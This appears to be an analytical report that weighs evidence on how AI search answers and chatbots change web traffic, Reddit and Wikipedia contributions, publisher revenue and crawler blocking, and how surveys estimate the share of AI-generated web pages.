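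Small communities had the largest percentage gains. Comments rose by about 56% in those with 239 to 2,080 subscribers, but by only 10% in those with more than 12,385. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI Overviews brought people to discussions they would not have found through ordinary search or Reddit's feed.

They explain the increase with two opposing effects. The *replacement effect* occurs when a summary gives people what they wanted, so they don't visit the source. The *discovery effect* occurs when a summary leads people to a source that it can't fully replace. For example, a summary can give the time of an island ferry, but someone thinking of moving there may want to read what residents say about the winters and ask them questions.

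To test this, the researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to sort the communities into fact-based and experience-based ones. Experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 for fact-based ones.

This result supports the theory less than it seems to. The model labeled a community fact-based if people could get most of its value from the posts alone, without comments or interaction. Experience-based communities therefore probably had more comments to begin with, and a community with more comments can gain more than a quieter one even if both grow at the same rate. Fact-based communities also gained comments, so replacement did not outweigh discovery in either group. The evidence for replacement comes from other sites, such as Wikipedia.

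### Are adult communities a fair comparison?

Adult communities are a useful comparison group because they share Reddit's software with the ordinary communities, so an outage or a redesign affects both. Zhang and colleagues also searched Google by hand to confirm that AI Overviews cited no adult communities.

About 98% of the people who post in adult communities don't appear in the ordinary ones. This limits spillover between the groups, but it also means the study compares two populations with different reasons for using Reddit. Their activity would not necessarily have followed parallel trends for a year.

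The adult communities' own decline accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated gain in comments (3.4 of 12.6). The result for commenters is less affected, because the average number in adult communities barely changed, from 12.95 to 12.66 a day. Age-verification laws seem an unlikely cause of the decline. The American laws apply to sites where adult material makes up a large share of the content, commonly a third, and Reddit falls well below that. Britain's rules took effect only in the last week of the main study period.

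Changes in Google's ordinary rankings are a bigger worry. In February 2024 Reddit licensed its content to Google, and in March a Google update sent much more search traffic to Reddit. Zhang and colleagues found no divergence in comments between the groups in the 30 days after each event. But new readers may take months to start commenting. If ordinary discussions kept gaining from better rankings over the following year while adult ones did not, the result would look like an effect of AI Overviews.

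The increase in comments also stays statistically significant only if any later drift between the groups was at most 30% as large as the largest drift before the launch. For the increase in commenters, the limit is 50%. The study is decent evidence that AI Overviews did not reduce discussion on Reddit, and weaker evidence that they increased it by 12%.

### What happened after AI Mode

AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December 2025 to see what happened after its global launch on 21 August. Their estimates imply the following gains relative to adult communities:

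| Gain per community per day | Before AI Mode | After AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, experience-based | 17.2 | 4.6 |
| Comments, fact-based | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Commenters, experience-based | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Commenters, fact-based | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared, and the extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%. By November, the monthly estimates for all ordinary communities combined were too small to distinguish from zero.

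People's growing trust in AI answers could have had a similar effect, but the researchers argue that it would have built up gradually. The gains were steady from April to July, then dropped after the launch. Britain's age checks can't easily explain the drop either, because if they discouraged people from using adult communities, the ordinary ones would have looked better by comparison.

These figures would also reflect anything else that affected ordinary communities that autumn. But the second randomized trial also found that AI Mode reduced visits to Reddit, so the direction of the effect is credible.

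### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best-known fall in contributions came before AI Overviews, on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Zhang and colleagues report that Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found a 25% fall in questions there within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Burtch, Lee and Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow but nothing comparable on Reddit, and attributed the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties.

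The 25% figure dates from the first generation of chatbots and doesn't measure how active Stack Overflow is now. The mechanism also differs from the one in the island example, where the author writes less because fewer people read her guide. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot no longer needs to ask anyone, so the question and its answers never appear on the public web. The loss could be small if the question repeated an old one, but larger if it concerned a bug that no earlier page described.

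### People who started using chatbots

Other researchers have followed individuals instead of websites. Padilla, Lam and colleagues used desktop browsing records of more than a million Americans from 2022 and 2023, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. They found 2,041 people who had started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard at least weekly, and compared them with people who started later.

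For about 20 weeks, the new users searched as much as before. Their searches then fell to 21.7% below their earlier average. Searches with words such as "how" and "why" dropped sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. The researchers interpret the delay as the time people needed to learn which questions a chatbot could answer well.

After people took up a chatbot, their page loads on the 500 biggest sites did not fall significantly, but their page loads on the smallest sites fell by 41.8%. These small sites, about 4.5 million in all, made up a quarter of all traffic. If one in ten of a small site's readers had taken up a chatbot, the site would have lost about 4% of its page loads.

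People chose when to start using a chatbot, so a new job or a college course could have changed both their chatbot use and their browsing. Early users were also atypical, and the chatbots they used were unreliable. Wikipedia seemed to lose nothing in that first year, and the researchers suggest that people still needed an authoritative source because chatbots made things up.

Zhang and colleagues report that Gholami, Firullo and colleagues found that people who took up language models visited a larger number of websites. This can be true even if small sites get less traffic in total. For example, someone who used to load 100 pages on ten small sites might now load 58 pages on 15 of them.

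### Korean Wikipedia's translation tool

Language models can also increase contributions by making them easier to produce. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies WikiVault, a tool that a Korean Wikipedia editor built with support from Wikimedia Korea. It mainly translates articles from English Wikipedia, but it can also draft new ones from sources it finds through Google. An editor checks the text before publishing it, and a tag in the article's history records that the editor used the tool. These tags let the study identify AI-assisted text with unusual reliability, though one of its authors is a member of Wikimedia Korea.

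In the tool's first ten months, only 55 editors used it, most of them experienced. Their assisted work made up 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of all added content. The editors would have written some of this material anyway, so these shares don't measure how much the tool increased output. Song and colleagues also compared matched editors and articles and interviewed ten of the users. They concluded that the tool greatly expanded what this small group could produce, and that the resulting articles were longer and attracted more readers.

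The tool's users spent more of their time checking and maintaining articles, but new text still arrived faster than the community could review it. Editors organized extra reviews and eventually limited use of the tool. The translations also kept English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to present it. A reader who checks a Korean article against the English one may find that they agree only because one was translated from the other.

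The articles' length and readership don't show that they were accurate. Song and colleagues note that editors used to rely on signs of quality such as good grammar, a clear structure and apparent sources, which language models make less reliable. The review backlog is a reason for concern about the articles' quality, but it doesn't measure how good they are.

### How the results fit together

The type of content explains part of the contrast between Wikipedia and Reddit. An encyclopedia consists mostly of facts that a summary can repeat, while a discussion offers other people's experience and a chance to reply. But the Wikipedia study also counted visits while the Reddit study counted comments, and Reddit could have lost visits in the same months in which it gained comments. Suppose that a community has 1,000 visitors and ten comments a day. If 200 of those visitors, none of whom would have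 commented, stop coming because AI Overviews answer their questions, and AI Overviews bring 20 new visitors, one of whom comments, then visits fall by 18% and comments rise by 10%.

The interface also matters. Early chatbots mostly answered from training data and didn't link to sources, and in those years Stack Overflow received fewer questions and small websites had fewer page loads. After AI Overviews were introduced, with links next to a short summary, ordinary Reddit communities grew. Most of that gain disappeared after the introduction of AI Mode, which also has links but can answer follow-up questions. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from comparing different sites in different years.

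Small communities gained in one study while small websites lost in another, partly because a small subreddit belongs to a huge site that Google indexes closely and pays for content. The island author's guide has no such backing, so her prospects are probably closer to those of the small websites.

The evidence on contributions is thin. Comments on Reddit rose, but Zhang and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no clear effect on the number of new submissions or the number of people posting them. This doesn't rule out an effect. Submissions matter for the feedback loop because they start the discussions that later AI answers can draw on. For Wikipedia, Song and colleagues say earlier research on generative AI found muted effects on editing. None of these results shows that people wrote less because AI answers took away their readers, since Stack Overflow lost questions because people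 had less need to ask them and Korean Wikipedia gained text because editors had a new tool.

That link is plausible, because an older natural experiment on Chinese Wikipedia, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that the size of the community affects people's incentive to contribute. None of these studies tested whether AI Overviews have the same effect, but researchers could do so with Wikipedia's public edit histories. They could check whether the English articles that lost the most search visits also received fewer edits than their German and French counterparts, and whether errors in them lasted longer. They would need to look mainly at 2024 and early 2025, because Google began to introduce AI Overviews in EU countries in March 2025.

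## What publishers report and how they respond

Large publishers release figures on their traffic and costs several times a year, usually for investors, regulators or courts, and often while seeking payment from AI companies.

| Publisher | Measure | Change | Interest at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis (CNET, IGN, PCMag) | Visits from unpaid Google results, third quarter of 2026 against a year earlier | −37% | Suing OpenAI over copyright, open to licensing deals |
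| People Inc. (People, Allrecipes, Investopedia) | All visits to its 19 main sites, same quarters | −26% | Sells licences to AI companies |
| USA TODAY Co. | Monthly unique visitors, same quarters | −14% | Suing Google for $901 million |
| DMG Media (Daily Mail, Metro) | Desktop click rate on Daily Mail links, searches with an AI Overview against searches without one, June and July 2025 | −89% | Asking the CMA to make Google pay |
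| Le Monde | Audience since AI Overviews reached France, as of September 2026 | No fall | Sells subscriptions, which are growing |

These numbers can't be ranked against each other, since only the Ziff Davis figure measures a fall in search visits.

### From 89% to about 12%

The largest reported drop in clicks comes from DMG Media's submission to the British regulator, *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*. When a Daily Mail link ranked in the top ten, people clicked on it 25.23% of the time if Google showed no overview and 2.79% of the time if it did. Like Pew's study, this compares different searches, so it may exaggerate the effect of overviews.

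The company also reported that overviews appeared on nearly 14% of the search terms it tracked in Britain. If clicks fell by 89% on 14% of searches and stayed the same on the rest, total search clicks would fall by about 12%. That fits an October 2025 comment by the Daily Mail's search director, quoted in Briefly's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*. She said the drop had not been catastrophic for traffic, because overviews were missing for many of the search terms that matter to the paper.

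Authoritas, the analytics company that supplied DMG Media's data, found a smaller effect across British publishers, with clickthrough rates falling by almost 50% per query (Brooker, 2025, *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*). This is closer to the 38% in the randomized trial.

Comparing clicks on a single query over time avoids some of these problems. The PPA, a British trade body for magazines, describes a lifestyle publisher whose article on getting rid of a household insect stayed on Google's first page for a year. The number of people who saw the link held fairly steady, but the share who clicked fell from 5.1% to 0.6%. A lost ranking can't explain that fall, but this is still only one query, chosen to support a case for regulation.

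### What else could explain the losses

Ziff Davis reported a 23% fall in Google referrals a year before the 37% fall, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). Together, the two falls removed about 51% of the original visits (1 − 0.77 × 0.63). In the trial, an overview removed 38% of organic clicks, or 47% when it was at the top of the page. So even if Google had gone from showing no overviews to showing one at the top of every relevant search, the trial's rates would not quite account for Ziff Davis's loss. Overviews may reduce clicks to its sites more than to the average site, and AI Mode and chatbots may have taken further visits. Lower rankings or weaker demand could also have contributed.

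Rijo reports that USA TODAY Co.'s advertising income from search visitors and similar sources fell by 32%. The company blamed fewer search referrals, the loss of an advertising partner and a new Google rule that penalizes sites that interfere with the browser's back button.

Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and changed its rankings in August, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman split visits to 30 large news sites by how people arrived. Before May 2024, search visits were stable but direct visits, such as those from people typing in the address, were falling. After that, both fell. People who go straight to a news site don't see a summary on a results page first, so the fall in direct visits suggests that something else was also reducing the audience.

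Southern (2026), in *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*, notes that growth in app use and subscriptions makes the French newspaper's result harder to interpret. A publisher can lose search visitors and still report a steady audience if its subscribers read more. Web traffic also falls when loyal readers move from a website to its app, even though they are still reading.

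Publishers with large losses get more coverage. Among 19 members of the trade body Digital Content Next, losses of Google traffic in May and June 2025 ranged from 1% to 25%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

### Visits across the whole web

Totals for the whole web avoid that selection problem but have others. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) describes a series from the research company SparkToro, based on estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. In that series, visits to the million most popular websites fell by 12.2% between the first quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2026.

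The fall in visits was uneven. The ten biggest sites' share of visits rose from 22.5% to 24.4%, while the share going to sites ranked below 100,000 fell from about 13.7% to 12.8%. Given the fall in total visits, this implies that the top ten lost roughly 5% of their visits and the lowest-ranked group lost roughly 18%.

SparkToro also calculated that visits per internet user fell by 29.2%, because the number of people online grew by about 24%. Rijo points out that the publisher of those figures attributed much of a jump in 2025 to revised official statistics for India and China, so the true fall per user is probably smaller. The series also excludes app use. It starts from a peak in early 2022, months before ChatGPT and two years before AI Overviews, so AI answers can't have caused the first part of the decline.

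A count of visits doesn't show how many searches ended without a click. The zero-click figures that publishers quote can mislead. DMG Media cites Similarweb data that compares a zero-click share of 48% for all Daily Mail searches in May 2024 with 68.8% a year later for only those with an AI Overview. Because the figures cover different sets of searches, they don't measure a trend.

### Staff cuts and new formats

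How publishers respond matters more for the feedback loop. Ziff Davis expects to cut its headcount by 10% by the end of 2026, and its chief executive told analysts that "we're not planning on a search recovery". USA TODAY Co. has a $100 million cost-cutting programme. People Inc. is cutting 195 jobs (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*).

These cuts don't translate directly into less writing. AI now writes more than 90% of the proposed code changes at Ziff Davis, so some of the people leaving may be programmers whose work a model can do. USA TODAY Co. and People Inc. also have shrinking businesses unrelated to search. People Inc.'s print revenue fell by 16%, or $25 million, in the year.

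Publishers are also moving work away from open web pages. Ziff Davis is putting more into video, apps, email and shopping on social media, and People Inc. into video series, events and apps. Others are concentrating on subscriptions and newsletters. These newsrooms may report as much as before, but publish less of it on open web pages that a crawler can copy. If the island author moved her ferry times into a paid newsletter, her subscribers would still get the right pier, but it would no longer be on the open web.

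Publishers may also respond by using AI to write copy. For example, a language model drafted Abu-Fadel's article from a column in The Verge, and a human editor then revised it. One site's practice doesn't show how common this is.

### What changed on news pages

Zhao and Berman looked for such changes in the code of the 30 news sites, using the 100 biggest retail sites as a comparison group. The table shows how the news sites changed relative to the retailers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

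| Type of page element | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Article and section blocks | −31% |
| Buttons, forms and other interactive parts | +68% |
| Advertising and targeting components | +50% |
| Images, video and other media | +41%, but not clearly different from zero |

The number of distinct article URLs also fell moderately. If publishers had responded to language models by adding large amounts of cheaply produced text to their sites, both text measures should have risen.

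Zhao and Berman interpret the results as a shift toward formats that a language model can't easily copy. The results are also consistent with publishers losing readers and showing more advertisements to those who remained. The method counts pieces of code, so a redesign that merges three article blocks into one would look like a loss of text even if no words were removed. It also doesn't distinguish an investigation from a rewritten press release.

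In Zhao and Berman's data, publishers' hiring declined after the pandemic, but hiring of writers, editors and similar staff declined more slowly than other hiring. Relative to other jobs, advertisements for these editorial staff therefore rose by about 7.6 a month after November 2022. For example, if a publisher's monthly advertisements fall from 40 to 30 for other roles and from 10 to 8 for writers and editors, editorial advertisements show a relative gain of 8, although the publisher is trying to hire a fifth fewer writers and editors.

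The study mostly covers the period before AI Overviews. It is decent evidence that large newspapers didn't respond to the first chatbots by replacing writers with AI-generated text. It can't show what they did after search visits began to fall, and it doesn't cover one-person sites, which can close when one person decides to stop.

### Blocking AI crawlers

A publisher can also try to keep its work away from AI systems, usually with a robots.txt file that names crawlers and the pages each should not visit. The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it. It also doesn't cover crawlers the publisher hasn't named, unless the publisher blocks all crawlers by default and loses its place in search engines too.

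News publishers block AI crawlers far more often than other sites do. About 75% of the 30 news sites Zhao and Berman studied blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. The rate was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among the top retailers. Peyronnet cites rates of about 25% for the top thousand sites on the web and 10% for the top million.

Sometimes a platform blocks AI crawlers on behalf of its writers, who don't have to do anything themselves. The blogging service Medium announced in 2023 that it would do this, according to a reference in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

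Blocking AI bots seems to have cost large publishers some visits. Zhao and Berman compared sites that had blocked them with sites that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after blocking. Three traffic sources gave similar estimates. One was a panel of real households, so the missing visitors were probably not just the blocked bots, but the margin of error for that panel included zero. Over longer periods the estimates stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Sites ranked from 101 to 500 showed no loss.

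The speed of the effect is puzzling. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler in September can hardly change what a chatbot has learned by October. An effect through retrieval could appear that quickly, though AI services sent little traffic to publishers before May 2024. Only 24 sites in the main sample blocked crawlers, and many did so within a few months of each other, so another event that affected these sites could have influenced the result. Randomly changing the blocking dates didn't reproduce the loss, which is evidence against pure chance. The 7% figure is still a poor forecast for today's publishers, because AI answers now play a much larger part in search.

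### What is left for training

Uneven blocking changes the mix of text that AI developers can collect. Suppose news sites supply 10% of the text on the web, that 75% of that text becomes unavailable, and that 10% of everything else does too. News then makes up

2.5 / (2.5 + 81) = 3%

of what remains. Peyronnet argues that the pages left over get worse, because restrictions are most common among high-quality media. Someone who publishes 200 unchecked island guides has no reason to block a crawler and may be hoping for a citation.

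The real loss is probably smaller than this sum. Old web archives still contain pages from before the blocking began, some crawlers ignore the file, and other sites repeat what newspapers report. Developers can also buy licences. The loss mainly affects new reporting from publishers that block crawlers and don't sell licences, and developers who can't afford them.

### Opting out of Google's answers

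Blocking OpenAI does not keep a publisher's pages out of AI Overviews, which rely on Google's search index. Until 2026, a publisher had no way to leave AI Overviews without harming its ordinary search results. The "nosnippet" tag kept a page out of AI Overviews but also removed the short extract under its normal link. The Google-Extended setting controlled whether Google could use a page to train Gemini models and to answer questions in the Gemini app, but it did not affect whether the page appeared in AI Overviews.

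In June 2026 Google announced a separate switch for opting out of its AI features, available first to some British website owners and later to others. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out gets no links or visits from AI features, and its ranking elsewhere doesn't change. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, also forbids Google to lower a site's ranking for opting out.

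Site owners have had to decide whether to opt out of Google's AI search features without knowing how many clicks the links in AI answers brought them. In August, Google's reports showed how often a site appeared in AI features but not how many people clicked. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains that the British rules require click data from December 2026 and controls for individual pages by March 2027. The article also says that a news site that opts out might lose its place in Google's "Top Stories" box when the box is inside an AI Overview, as it was in 15.5% of tracked American results that contained the box. Google hasn't confirmed that opting out would have this effect.

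The opt-out switch gives a publisher bargaining power only if Google can't find the same information elsewhere. In principle, this rewards exclusive reporting, but only until another site repeats it. Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out would help publishers much, as do Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, two scholars cited by Search Engine Journal. Radsch makes the same objection to any remedy that relies on publishers opting out one at a time.

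### Licences and pay-per-crawl

Licensing already makes a visible difference to revenue at some large publishers. At People Inc., licensing revenue rose by about $17 million (49%) to $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026. Total digital revenue rose by only $5 million, so it would have fallen by about 4% without the extra licensing income. The licensing figure includes Apple News and other partners as well as AI companies, so AI developers paid only part of it.

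Google has a licensing pilot with about 400 news publishers, including The Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times. Abu-Fadel adds that Google is reportedly testing payments for material used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. These publishers are a tiny part of the web, so Sadeddine and colleagues' doubts about small publishers still apply.

Pay-per-crawl is meant to let smaller sites charge crawlers a small fee for each page fetched, instead of refusing them. The site's server must be able to turn away crawlers that don't pay, since robots.txt can't block them. TollBit, a company that DMG Media cites, is building a marketplace for such sales.

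A fee per fetch may not replace the income that one author loses. At a tenth of a penny per fetch, crawlers would have to fetch the island author's pages 900,000 times a year to replace the £900 she lost. An answer engine that keeps a copy can use one fetch for thousands of answers. A fee per answer would follow readers' interest more closely, but the author would have to trust the engine's count.

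### Courts and regulators

American courts have so far given publishers little help. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolized search, declined to make Google let publishers opt out of its AI products. He explained that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher", according to Radsch. Mehta has since dismissed antitrust claims that the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media brought over AI answers, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. USA TODAY Co.'s separate antitrust case against Google is due for trial in April 2027.

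Britain has gone furthest in changing what Google must offer. The CMA requires Google to provide the controls and click data, and to take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly. It has not made Google pay publishers, though it has promised further work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. DMG Media warned in 2025 that publishers might wait two to four years for payment under the British system.

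The European Commission and the Brazilian and Indian competition authorities were still examining Google's AI search in November 2026, according to Radsch. The Brazilian case bears most directly on the reward for writing because it concerns payment to publishers.

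## Surveys of how much of the web is AI-generated

There is no public record of which web pages were produced with a language model. To find out how common they are, researchers sample the web and run a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote or edited a text.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scored 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of web pages, first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes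 as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles with a publication date.

| Survey | What it counts | AI share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 10% | July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | 24% | August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | July 2026 |
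| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | 35% | First half of 2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles | 50% | First quarter of 2026 |

The 10% and 24% figures estimate prevalence, the AI-generated share of all existing pages. The 35% and 50% figures cover only recently published pages. They are higher mainly because so many existing pages are older than ChatGPT. Graphite counts articles that are mostly AI-generated, while the other surveys also count pages that a model substantially edited. Their totals could therefore include the island author's guide if she wrote it herself and had a chatbot polish it.

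### How detector errors distort the count

A detector can wrongly flag human text (a false positive) or miss AI text. Open Pangram, the main detector in Visokay and colleagues' survey, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. On a standard benchmark, it detected 72% of fully AI-generated English texts. The table applies those two rates to 10,000 pages.

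| | 2% of pages are AI-generated | 33% of pages are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages that the detector flags | 144 | 2,376 |
| Human pages that it flags by mistake | 441 | 302 |
| Share of all pages flagged | 5.9% | 26.8% |

When only 2% of pages are AI-generated, the detector reports almost three times the true share, and three-quarters of the pages it flags are human. When 33% are AI-generated, it reports too little, because it misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones. If both error rates are known, the correction is

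true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate).

In the first column, this gives (5.85 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or 2%.

Visokay and colleagues used a more detailed version of this correction, with different error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated false positives from 30 archives that predate 2022. To check that people had written those old pages, they ran a random sample of 20,100 through Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the company behind Open Pangram. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

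The harder problem is that error rates may have changed since 2022, and newer archives contain no pages that researchers can assume humans wrote. The main analysis let the error rates change once, after the end of 2021. Every version that also let prevalence change over time put the August 2026 figure between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a small pilot that let the false-positive rate change gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, because a rising false-positive rate could then account for a rise in flagged pages.

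A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to provide independent evidence on English pages, but it was nearly useless on real web pages. In the most recent archives, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The 24% figure therefore depends mostly on one detector. It is the best available estimate of prevalence, but its published margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, makes it look more precise than it is.

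*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) also proposes reducing errors by judging a whole website from several of its pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) classifies whole sites too. A detector that wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written pages at random would flag three or more of five pages on fewer than one in a thousand human-written sites. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster on particular sites, so the real gain is probably smaller. The clustering suggests that page templates set off the detector.

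### Why the surveys disagree

Pew estimated the prevalence of AI-generated content at 10%, counting only English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimated 24% overall but 33% for English pages, so the comparable figures are 10% and 33%. Both surveys used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, so neither the archive nor the detector explains the difference.

Most of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from the pages that Visokay and colleagues excluded. They removed login screens, menus and other pages with little text, which left 58% of the pages in the archives. If the removed pages contained no AI text, a prevalence of 33% would fall to about 19% of all English pages. The researchers estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages without this filtering. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it. The two surveys also set different thresholds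 for flagging a page, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

The two 35% figures match partly by coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues measured pages that were new in early 2025, while Pew's figure covers pages published since ChatGPT's release, including those from 2023, when AI text was rarer. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. Pew's 35% therefore comes from at most about 1,500 pages in the July sample, and dated pages may not be typical of the web.

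Graphite's 50% figure covers only articles and lists whose pages contain code identifying them as articles. Site owners often add that code for search engines, so the sample may lean toward sites that compete for search traffic. Graphite tested its three detectors on articles written entirely by a model, and they missed less than 2% on average. It did not test them on AI drafts that a person had rewritten, which they might miss more often.

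### Where the AI-generated text is

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI-generated text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The top tier consists of a few hundred sites, such as those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The lower tiers contain small business, local organization and personal sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service.

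Since December 2021, prevalence has risen by 24 percentage points in the two lowest tiers and by 16 points in the rest of the web. The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the overall increase, largely because they hold 71% of the pages.

People probably encounter less AI-generated text than its prevalence suggests. In PageRank's model, a person who follows links at random spends about 30% of the time on the top tier, which holds about 4% of pages over the whole period. Real readers don't follow links at random, but they also visit big sites more than small ones.

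Differences between other kinds of page are also large:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |

The estimate for pages without English is the least certain. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI-generated texts in a benchmark covering eight other languages, so the estimate depends on a large correction. It ranged from 13% to 18% under different assumptions, but the estimated AI-generated share of English-only pages remained much higher.

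News sites seem to contain less AI-generated text than the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues cite Russell and colleagues' audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, and most of these were in small local papers.

All the Common Crawl figures cover only pages its crawler can reach, so they leave out most social media and any site that blocks the crawler. Since news publishers block AI crawlers more often than other sites do, the crawlable web may contain a larger share of AI-generated text than the web that people read.

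### Is the growth slowing down?

According to Visokay and colleagues, prevalence rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite's data instead seem to show growth slowing. The AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed close to 50% from early 2025 to early 2026.

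Prevalence can keep rising after the share of new pages levels off, because new pages gradually replace old ones. Roughly,

yearly growth in prevalence = share of the web replaced each year × (AI share of new pages − prevalence).

If Graphite's articles were typical of all new pages, the AI share of new pages would have averaged roughly 35% in the earlier period, 29 points above the average prevalence of about 6%. In the later period, it would have averaged about 50%, 33 points above the average prevalence of about 17%. If the web replaced its pages at a steady rate, prevalence should have grown only slightly faster in the later period, but its estimated growth nearly doubled.

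This could be because AI-generated text spread faster in product descriptions and on company pages than in articles, or because owners used AI to revise existing pages. Open Pangram may also have produced more false positives in recent years, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Pew's uncorrected figures also accelerate, with the share of .com pages rising from 1.6% to 5.5% over the two years to early 2025 and then to 9.4% by early 2026, but they come from the same detector. The evidence that prevalence has risen a lot since 2022 is much stronger than the evidence that its growth has accelerated.

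### What changed in the text

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI-generated text by checking whether features of new pages rose or fell with the monthly share of AI-generated text. Two of the six correlations were statistically significant. In months with more AI-generated text, pages were more similar in meaning and more of them had a positive tone.

Pages that the detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average similarity of 0.070, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.053 for other pages. The AI pages' average was 33% higher, but two random AI pages still had very little in common. The difference in tone was larger, with average positivity scores of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for other pages.

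Neither comparison controls for subject matter. Product descriptions tend to be cheerful and similar to one another, whoever writes them. If businesses use AI more than other writers do, this alone could produce some of both differences. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that the similarity score is also affected by text length. This could skew the comparison, because Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated text on 30% of pages with at least 300 words but only 15% of those with fewer than 150.

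Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the AI share and the rate of false statements, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed there was one. The test was small, with fifty people each checking claims from five articles. On average, they covered fewer than eight articles a month, with at most five claims from each. The study also counted a claim as false only if a checker found reliable evidence against it, so a travel guide's outdated directions to a pier might be marked "not enough evidence". The result makes a sharp rise in obvious falsehoods unlikely, but it provides little evidence about small errors on obscure subjects.

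They also found no significant rise in uniformity of style. Their measure compared which three-character sequences appeared in each pair of pages, so it could easily miss phrases or sentence patterns that many pages share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in programming work, where submissions became more alike in syntax with no comparable loss of variety in meaning. Whether AI makes writing more uniform seems to depend on the kind of work and on what researchers measure.

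### New habits of wording

Bestvater and colleagues counted several features that language models are known to overuse, on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve", "crucial" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
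| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Words typical of AI writing became twice as common within a year and then leveled off, while em dashes increased only later, probably because newer models write differently. Anyone who tracked AI-generated text by those words alone would have concluded that it stopped spreading in 2024.

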